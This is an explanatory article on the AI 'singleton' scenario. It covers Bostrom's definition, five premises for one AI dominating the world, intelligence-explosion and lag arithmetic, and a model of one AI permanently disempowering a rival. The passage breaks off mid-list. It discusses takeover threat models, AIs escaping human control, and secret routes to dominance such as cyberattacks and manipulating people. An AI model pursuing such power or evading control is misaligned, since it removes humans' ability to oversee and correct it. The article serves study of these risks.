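# The singleton scenario: whether one AI could dominate the world without needing anyone's cooperation

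## What a singleton is, and what the AI version claims

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, borrowing the mathematical word for a set with one member. Much of the present interest in singletons is about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system that got far enough ahead of everyone else could become that agency, and whether it could do so without the cooperation of people or other AIs.

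The idea belongs to macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect civilisation over the very long run. Bostrom pioneered the field, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Macrostrategy*. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* at Oxford studied topics including threats to human survival and the effects of future AI.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006), a short note based on informal remarks he published in 2002, is the standard statement of the idea. In his account, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach of Earth. The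 universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

His examples of possible singletons include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine (one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain) could also be a singleton, provided that nobody could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Another example is the "transcending upload", a human mind that is copied into a computer, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then takes over the world.

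Two further examples have no ruler. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and Bostrom would count those values and everyone who holds them, together, as an "agency" in a broad sense. The second is a moral code that enforces itself, such as one whose followers must favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check on one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, and it may spread to everyone. The code amounts to a singleton only if it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, so a universal habit of keeping promises would presumably not qualify.

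According to Bostrom, these cases share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. In such problems, arms races among them, everyone would do better if all acted together, but each party on its own has reason not to. A less familiar example led him to the concept in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sket

ched how evolution might go wrong in a world of digital minds. Such minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be fast. Agents that spent part of their resources on "hobbies", activities that people value but that bring no competitive return, would lose ground to agents that did not. A society could correct for this by taxing the agents without hobbies, but a neighbouring society without the tax would then outcompete it. Bostrom concluded that the tax might work only if there was just one independent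 agent at the highest level of organisation, an arrangement he called a singleton.

Bostrom added straight away that a singleton need not be a monolith, and the later note develops the point. Like a liberal democratic state, a singleton could contain millions of people pursuing their own ends, with its inhabitants or their elected representatives deciding its goals. A superintelligent machine in that position might enforce only a few conditions, such as basic security, and people might hardly notice it from day to day. It might even encourage diversity within its domain if that helped it reach its goals. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as a large human bureaucracy. These are possibilities, not forecasts. In *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out that a singleton does not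 have to support a civilisation and may obliterate it on coming to power.

The concept is broad enough to include cases where values merely converge. Nobody in those cases decides anything on behalf of the whole, so "single decision-making agency" is something of a stretch. An Effective Altruism Forum entry on the term, by a contributor called Pablo, draws on Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord for a more workable test, under which humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

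The singleton hypothesis is Bostrom's claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form some kind of singleton. He called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to a long historical trend towards larger units of social organisation, and to technologies such as surveillance and AI that might make a single order easier to set up. He also said that cryptography could make some centralised singletons harder to form. He described a decisive lead in AI as one of several routes to a singleton. The hypothesis sets no date, so several more centuries of rival powers would not refute it.

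### World government, hegemony, monopoly and decisive advantage

Bostrom treats a world government in the ordinary sense as one of many types of singleton. But not every world government would be a singleton. A world parliament whose member states kept armies strong enough to defy it could not put down threats, whatever powers its constitution gave it.

Hegemony is weaker than a singleton, because the other states still raise their own taxes and command their own armies. The political scientist Taras, in *From unipolarity to multipolarity*, refers to a hegemonic order that the United States has managed since 1991. Scholars of international relations describe these arrangements by counting great powers. A 2025 report by the Munich Security Conference defines a unipolar system as one with a single great power and no rivals. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford,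 calls unipolar systems the rarest in history and holds that the logic of the balance of power will continue to govern states unless there is global governance or a universal empire. A singleton would be such an exception, because nobody would be left to balance against it.

Writers on AI use "unipolar" and "multipolar" in a stronger sense, which can mislead readers. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and contrast it with an outcome in which there are several superintelligences. More generally, an outcome is unipolar if one dominant power of any kind shapes the future, and multipolar if several powers shape it and none can eliminate the others.

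Some writers also apply the word "singleton" to companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a belief that one firm would build artificial general intelligence, keep hold of it through scale and an early start, and sell access to the rest of the world. The paper rejects this as the "singleton fallacy", partly because open-source development continues outside any one company's control. That may be right about the market, but it settles little about singletons in Bostrom's sense, because a state can still tax, break up or seize a monopolist. The paper also observes that a government with only one capable AI vendor would have no leverage over that vendor. Such dependence could be a step towards political power, but it is still a long way from supremacy.

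A singleton is most easily confused with a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom also defined, as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, tightened this to having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. That standard is very demanding, since a leader that could not find one of its opponents' submarines would not meet it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds permanence, so that an actor with the advantage can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. These definitions all describe an actor's ability to dominate the world, whereas a singleton is the order that exists once an actor has done so. A singleton could also grow out of a treaty or a shared morality, without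 anyone ever having such an advantage.

### Four hard cases

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents these years as an opportunity to create a singleton, which the US government discussed but did not take. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares superintelligence to the bomb as a source of decisive advantage, and recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947. The bomb's advantage may not have been decisive. The American arsenal was small at first, bombers had to carry it past air defences, and the Soviet Union had fought on after losing much territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. In a LessWrong discussion of *the abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one commenter guesses that killing millions of people was politically unacceptable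 when nobody could call it self-defence, and infers that whether an advantage is decisive depends on one's values.

Even if the United States had the ability to stop every rival and chose not to use it, it did not meet Bostrom's other condition, because Washington had no control over taxation or territory in the Soviet sphere. At most, it might have been able to found a singleton. An argument about AI has to establish separately that a lead exists, that it is big enough, and that its holder is willing to use it.

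In 2000 the United States had no rival great power, so the system was unipolar by the standards of international relations. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) defend this standard in *The Myth of Multipolarity*. They argue that polarity depends on resources, above all military and economic ones, so the later American failures to pacify Afghanistan and Iraq or to solve many global problems do not show that the world was multipolar. Such failures do count against calling the United States a singleton, because the essential property of a singleton is that it solves global coordination problems. Russia could also still have destroyed American cities with its nuclear weapons. The United States in 2000 was therefore clearly a hegemon but not a singleton, and a country or a company could similarly lead the world in AI without being a singleton.

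Suppose that different owners run millions of copies of one AI model around the world. Sharing a design does not make the copies one agency. If each copy faithfully serves its owner, and the owners compete, the outcome is multipolar. If the copies share a final goal and work towards it together, whatever their owners tell them, they pass the test of behaving like a coherent agent, and the case resembles Bostrom's convergence of values. Two copies may instead each aim for its own survival and its own gain in resources, and then their likeness gives them a reason for conflict.

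Even willing copies would face limits on acting together. Takahashi draws on two results from distributed computing. When several machines hold the same information, no design can guarantee at once that the machines agree, that every request gets an answer and that the system tolerates a break in the network. A single failed machine can also stop a group from reaching agreement within any finite time. He grants that waiting for the failure to clear usually resolves both problems. The results therefore limit how fast a scattered agency could react, but they do not divide it into several agencies.

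The last case is a treaty that AIs enforce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements and might let states make binding commitments, which they now find very hard to do. A treaty that covered only weapons, and that any party could leave, would not create a singleton. If no party could leave, and the treaty settled enough of world affairs to coordinate them, it would come close to Bostrom's self-enforcing code, and the signatories together would be the agency at the top. But if the enforcing machines could rewrite the treaty and the signatories could not stop them, the machines would be that agency.

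### The AI claim in five premises

The dominant AI in this scenario would be a superintelligence, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required it to far outdo even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one human brain, such as holding a real-time conversation.

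The earlier definition of superintelligence includes "wisdom". If a superintelligence is wise by definition, we cannot ask whether a system clever enough to dominate the world would also be wise enough not to. The blog essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* also argues that Bostrom says too little about what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it in the book. Here, capability means skill at reaching whatever goals a system has, and wisdom means good judgement about which goals to pursue, within what limits, and whose interests to consider. The arguments for AI dominance require a very capable system, but whether that system would also be wise is a separate question.

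In the book Bostrom reasons that the first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, and would then be in a position to form a singleton. Several steps are packed into this. The claim that one AI could dominate the world without needing anyone's cooperation comes apart into five premises:

1. One AI system pulls far ahead of all the others.
2. Its lead is enough to defeat all its rivals combined, people and AIs together.
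3. The system would use its lead to take control.
4. It needs no one else, either to win control or to keep it.
5. Its intelligence would not bring with it a concern for others that stops it.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows why premises 1 and 2 should be kept separate. If today's best AI is at capability level 1, people who favour a race to build advanced AI seem to imagine some higher level N at which a system has a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even at level N−1. But progress may be more continuous, with no single decisive step. A system at level N might then be able to overwhelm a world that had only today's AI, but not a competitor at level N−1. A decisive advantage therefore depends on the lead over the nearest rival, and premise 2 requires more than that lead, because frightened rivals can join forces.

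Premise 3 concerns motive, and its usual support is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Someone could accept this and still deny premise 5, which concerns restraint, by arguing that a system intelligent enough to see the advantages of taking over would also understand the worth of other beings and hold back for that reason. Defenders of premise 5 answer with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

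Premise 4 is the one people most often leave unstated. Human rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, and an AI might need people to run power stations and chip factories, at least for a time. If premise 4 fails, an AI singleton is still possible, since Bostrom's definition does not require the agency at the top to be self-sufficient. But the AI would have to bargain with people or keep them working for it, and people who can withhold their work may have some power over the AI.

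The five premises also assume that the AI itself is the agency, whereas many warnings about AI and power concern the people who use it. Bostrom's 2002 paper already considered that a small group might form a world government by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme case in which millions of superintelligent systems help a single person seize power. It also notes that a decisive advantage could be used to stop every other AI programme by force. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy, but that an AI that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". If people stay in command, premises 3 and 5 become questions about human ambition and conscience, on which there is a long historical record,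 with nothing comparable for machines.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it can be weaker than it looks even if each one is plausible. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would be committed to only about 33 per cent for all five (0.8⁵). At 50 per cent each, the figure is about 3 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and the premises are related. A lead big enough to defeat everyone combined would probably also make it easier to do without their help, so a person convinced of premises 1 and 2 has some reason to think premise 4 more likely too.

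If either of the first two premises fails, several outcomes are possible, which Takahashi classifies by what prevents a singleton. In his multipolar scenario, a singleton remains technically possible, but treaties, politics or interactions among the AIs prevent one from forming. In his ecosystem scenario, AI progress levels off before any system can gain a decisive advantage, so many systems come to depend on one another and on people, in a network nobody can switch off. In his upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

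These obstacles don't apply to most of the singletons in Bostrom's note. A world republic could come about by negotiation between equals, with no AI far ahead of any other. A moral code spreads because those who adopt it benefit, and values converge without anyone defeating anyone. People could even agree to install a superintelligent machine as the singleton, in which case premises 1 to 4 would be irrelevant. A world dictatorship is closest to the AI claim, since a dictator would need a lead and the will to use it, but any dictator would still need other people.

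If an AI took lasting control of the world, the singleton hypothesis would be true, because an AI built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligence, whatever happens to its makers. But the hypothesis could also come true without an AI taking control, so it is at least as probable as the AI version and could be much more probable. For example, someone who thinks it absurd that one system could outpace all the others can still expect the world's states to federate within a thousand years.

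## How one AI system could pull far ahead of the others

Rival technology companies usually stay fairly close together, so anyone who accepts premise 1 has to explain why AI would be different. The usual explanation is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, which speeds up progress. Two projects could go through an explosion side by side, so the size of the gap also depends on the lag, which is the time by which the second project trails the first, and on how quickly the leader's discoveries reach its rivals.

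### The feedback loop

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design still better ones. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen through software alone. AI systems take over more and more of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. Since a developer can run many copies at once, its research workforce grows. Once the systems match human experts at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The larger workforce finds better algorithms and training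 methods, which make the next systems more capable and cheaper to run, and the developer then puts those systems to work on further research. Software suits this loop because a developer can deploy a better program almost at once, while better chips take years of construction and manufacturing.

Bostrom had already expressed the loop as a simple equation in *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows equals the effort that goes into improving it (optimisation power, O) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance, R), so dI/dt = O/R. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the project's engineers and the wider research community. At a point he calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

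If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work on itself, its capability grows exponentially, doubling in a fixed time. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth can be hyperbolic. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite time, called the singular point. In Bostrom's example, R = 1/I, and a constant outside effort c doubles the system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. After that the system adds its own effort, so dI/dt = (c + I)I. Counting from the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, the system is a thousand times as capable after 17.9 months, and the singular point comes at 18 months. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and physical limits on computing would end the process sooner.

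Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace recalcitrance with quantities that researchers can try to measure. Suppose the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed, and AI algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. If new improvements then arrive less than 1 per cent faster, percentage growth slows and the process eventually stalls. If they arrive exactly 1 per cent faster, growth is exponential. If they arrive more than 1 per cent faster, percentage growth speeds up.

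That total is the sum of two effects. The direct effect is that past discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder to find. The effect through AI is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up research. With made-up values of 0.4 for the direct effect and 0.5 for the effect through AI, the total is 0.9 and progress fades. If the effect through AI rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because AI could do all the research and still run short of ideas worth the effort to find.

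### How a lag becomes a gap

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one a fixed number of months behind. If growth is exponential, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant at 2^(lag / doubling time).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides a doubling time for the formula. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 3-month lag gives a ratio of about 1.8, and a 12-month lag gives about 10.

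If two AI systems improve at the same exponential rate, the absolute gap between them grows, but a leader that is 1.8 times as capable as its rival stays 1.8 times as capable. This complicates a common argument, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* attributes to supporters of a "dominance doctrine", that once AI does the research, progress compounds exponentially and any gap can only grow. For the ratio to grow, progress has to be faster than exponential, or the leader has to improve at a faster rate than the follower.

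If growth is slower than exponential, the ratio of the leader's progress to its rival's shrinks towards 1. For example, if progress is linear and starts from zero, a leader with a 3-month head start is a third ahead one year after it starts, but only about 5 per cent ahead after five years.

Hyperbolic growth makes a lead in time much more valuable. In the simplest case, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is (time left + lag) divided by time left, where "time left" is the time until the leader reaches the singular point. With a 3-month lag, the ratio is 4 when the leader is one month away and 31 when it is a tenth of a month away. Bostrom's own model gives a similar result. If a second project is three months behind, the leader is only 12 per cent ahead at the crossover but about 4.2 times as capable 17 months later. Rivals who saw the 12 per cent gap might not realise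 how much it would grow.

A system that completes tasks ten times as long is not ten times as powerful. The extra length might make little practical difference or might cross some important threshold, so even a correct ratio would not show whether the leader could defeat anyone. The ratio of 31 is doubtful because it comes from close to the singular point, where the formula is least believable. The arithmetic also assumes that the follower neither copies the leader nor spends more to catch up.

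Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the whole "takeoff", his name for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For takeoffs in between, either could happen.

One project can pull far ahead of another even if the second starts its takeoff before the first finishes. In one of Bostrom's examples, the leading project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. Its nearest rival is six months behind, so the leader finishes in month 12 and the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front passes the top and starts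 down the other side. He thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who likewise finds it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

### Lags in earlier technology races

To judge what lag to expect, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The last column below shows what each gap would mean if both sides were growing exponentially with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

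| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | about 12,500 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 | about 1,000 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | 2.2 |
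| Missile with several independent warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | about 100,000 |

The 36-month figure for the fusion bomb does not match the dates beside it. It fits the Soviet Union's first two-stage bomb, tested in 1955, better than the less powerful device of 1953.

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Three of the gaps lasted four months or less and the other three lasted three years or more, so an average would describe none of them well. The difference between the short and long gaps is enormous if AI keeps doubling at its present rate. The sample is also tiny and covers only one pair of rivals.

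The lag between the first to develop a technology and those who followed was once far longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, at least eleven hundred years after the Chinese. Ideas now travel faster, and in many of the Cold War technology races the side that was behind benefited from spying and published research. Seeing that something works can also encourage others to build it. But Bostrom doubts that the average lag could shrink to nothing, because some projects will have better staff or stumble on a better approach. A rival may need many months to switch approaches, even if it can watch everything the leader does.

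### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether a takeoff would happen inside one project. Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* argues that an AI that rewrites its own design is unlikely to improve at a pace people can follow. Either its improvements lead to too few others and it peters out, or they build on one another and it goes "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion. For the AI to improve at a pace in between, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

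One reader replied that in Yudkowsky's equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, the growth rate m can take any value, so there is no sharp line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky and the reader each had a point. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, steady exponential growth occurs only at the exact boundary between growth that fizzles out and growth that accelerates. But accelerating growth can start slowly, and the strength of the feedback loop can change over time.

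A FOOM could in principle take place across a whole industry, but Yudkowsky's *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* explains why he expected it in a single system. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Their thoughts are then in effect in different languages, even if both run the same source code. Sharing ideas is harder still if their designs differ. An AI could easily change its own code, but it would struggle to sell the change to an AI that works differently. Its improvements, and the further improvements they make possible, would therefore tend to remain within that one system.

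Hanson thought the "real sticking point" was whether one project could get far ahead of the others. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modules it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers follow common standards and share what they have, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. To break away, a project would need a long run of powerful insights into architecture that others lacked. He noted that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. He had seen no sign of such a run in AI research.

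The AI of the 2020s partly fits both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's expectations. The leading language models mostly share one basic architecture, the transformer, and learn from enormous amounts of text, which is close to Hanson's picture. Yet developers cannot simply transfer a skill from one model to a differently trained one, and each company trains its own models at great expense, much as Yudkowsky expected. Advances still spread between companies because researchers publish their methods or take them to new employers, and one model can learn from text that another has written.

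Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs traded improvements with one another, biological humans could not install them and would be like a country "that cannot adopt any of the new technologies". If so, AIs as a group could leave people behind. But this does not support premise 1, because the AIs could still be level with one another.

The size of the leading project also matters. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) observed that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. After a 1,000-fold rise in productivity, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even after a 10,000-fold rise it would produce only a modest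 fraction of world output. He agreed that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Today's developers are far bigger than Christiano's team. According to Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, so a smaller multiple would take one of them further. They are also far too conspicuous to surprise the world as a small, secret project might.

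Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive lead. The leader could keep its innovations to itself, sell its products to pay for more research, and lengthen its lead for as long as the money lasted. A "slow" takeoff might also be fast by ordinary standards. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the present rate.

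The argument depends on the leading project being able to keep its advances to itself while still earning money from AI. If it sells access to its best system, competitors can learn what the system can do and may be able to train their own systems on its output. If it hides the system, it protects its secrets but gives up that revenue. The project could instead keep its best model for internal research and sell a weaker one, which could work if the weaker model is still better than anything else on the market.

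### What could slow the leader down

The recent modelling helps distinguish obstacles that would stop an explosion from those that would only let others catch up. Diminishing returns could do both, because the leader must find new ideas, which usually get harder to find, while followers can use those already found. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) suggests that a leader might race ahead and then hit a bottleneck while the others close the gap.

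Economists use a number r, the returns to research effort, to summarise the balance between the growing AI workforce and the growing difficulty of research. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. A 3-month lag would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. These figures rest on limited historical data and assume full automation, which no company has yet achieved.

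AI research needs computing power (compute) for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, so a shortage of compute could hold back progress however many AI researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so compute would not necessarily be a bottleneck. But if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest models, compute could remain a limit even when AI does all the research work. The answer depends mainly on whether small experiments are a good guide to what works in large systems, and nobody outside the companies has enough data to settle that.

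A compute bottleneck would slow every project but favour the one with the most chips, so it would not necessarily make the field more equal. A lead in chips would be easier to see coming than a lead in ideas, because data centres are large and take years to build.

Some research tasks may also remain with people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which AI never takes over every task. Gains in efficiency let a given amount of compute do more research, and gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, a shortage of human work limits the value of all the other work. An intelligence explosion is still possible, since the human share can keep shrinking. The model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it cannot show whether experiments or training would slow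 or prevent an explosion. AI workers also can't easily shorten the longest training runs, which can take three months or more.

Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model development more than others, which would lead to "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. A leader in such a spurt could look unstoppable for some months and then stall, while its rivals went through the same spurt and caught up.

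A spurt could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, without getting much better at tasks that depend on slow feedback from the real world. A project could then be years ahead in machine learning research but only slightly ahead in biology or diplomacy. Premise 1 requires a broad lead, because a system that could only write better training code would struggle to take over the world.

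The loop does not yet appear strong enough for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate, from the speed-ups that AI engineers report, that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising lately, so they do not rule out its reaching 15 per cent soon.

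Leaks and imitation also weaken the case for a runaway leader, because they shorten the lag between projects even if the intelligence explosion is just as fast. Bostrom accepts that imitation works against a leader, but doubts that it helps a distant follower as much, since a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them. An AI could also keep secrets better than a company, since its parts would have no private interests and no rival could hire them away. This advantage applies only to a project that AI runs by itself, because human staff can leave and take what they know with them.

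Wu adds that rivals can catch up without stealing anything, because a breakthrough usually rests on knowledge that many teams share, and another team may soon reach it independently. This is plausible, but rivals would have to catch up much faster than usual during an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's example, repeating a discovery six months later was too late, though that would normally be fast.

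### Where the leads stand in late 2026

The public evidence does not show any developer breaking away. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead was worth roughly four months of progress. But on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied it. The two companies had been developing their models in parallel, and for a few days the release dates made Anthropic look further ahead than it was.

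Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind either. A May 2026 piece by Edwards and Emberson, cited by Chan and colleagues, is titled *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. At METR's doubling time, a four-month gap is a ratio of about 2.2. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an early Anthropic pitch deck, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those later cycles have yet to come, but for now the leaders' rivals are close behind.

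The feedback loop is getting stronger inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision had risen from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and 26 per cent is far from full automation. Still, a company that reached full automation even a few months before its competitors might then improve its AI faster than they did, in which case the arithmetic that assumes they all follow the same path would no longer apply.

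A strategy paper by RAND, an American research organisation, treats whether any single actor can build a decisive lead as one of five main uncertainties facing the United States (summarised by Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 473*). According to the paper, such a lead might be impossible because the technology spreads to other actors.

Public scores are also an imperfect guide because the leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. Companies use new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Current reporting rules either do not properly cover this internal use or do not say what companies should measure. The public gaps may be about right if every developer is holding back a model of similar strength, but a tie in November would not show whether one of them had a much better model already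 being used to build its successor.

Organizations have held secret leads of this kind before. Cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography from the early 1970s. Academic researchers published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, and the public learned of the agency's earlier work only much later.

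## Whether a lead would turn into control over everyone

A much stronger country can still fail to control a weaker one. Mateusz, writing on LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. The gap in technology is even wider between industrial countries and the islanders of North Sentinel, in the Bay of Bengal, yet the islanders have violently resisted outsiders who tried to make contact. An industrial country could take the island if it did not care how many islanders died, so the islanders' independence depends on outsiders' unwillingness to kill them. An AI that put no value on human lives would not have that restraint, though it would still face practical limits.

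The leader in premise 2 must also defeat all its rivals together, while they only have to stop it. Wu argues that building enough power to resist usually takes less time than building enough to dominate, so rivals who start late may still be ready in time. Turning a discovery into a weapon also takes time. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945.

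Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* uses a less demanding standard, under which an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and if it could plausibly bring itself to do so. It would not have to govern anyone at first, because its lead would keep growing. The possible routes Pimpale lists include new weapons, cyberattacks, control of industry and manipulation of people. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, work as open threats, while others work only if rivals do not know about them. An AI with no territory or army would presumably have to start with the secret ones.

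### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest between two AI systems to four lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time (LT)** runs from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's.
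- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, that AI can strike at time TT + AT. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready at time LT + TT + DT. The first AI wins, and the outcome is unipolar, if

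TT + AT < LT + TT + DT,

which simplifies to

AT < LT + DT.

Takeoff time does not affect which system wins, because both spend the same amount of time on it. A takeoff of ten days gives the same winner as one of ten years, as long as the other three times stay the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that this conflicts with Bostrom's comparison of two cyclists on a hill, in which the leader gains a decisive advantage because the gap widens during takeoff. The conflict arises because a finished defence always holds in their model, however much stronger the attacker has become.

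The second AI's delay favours the attacker. If an attack takes ten days and the second AI is eight days behind, it must finish its defence in less than two days. It will lose even if it can defend itself as quickly as the leader can attack.

The simple model makes eight assumptions:

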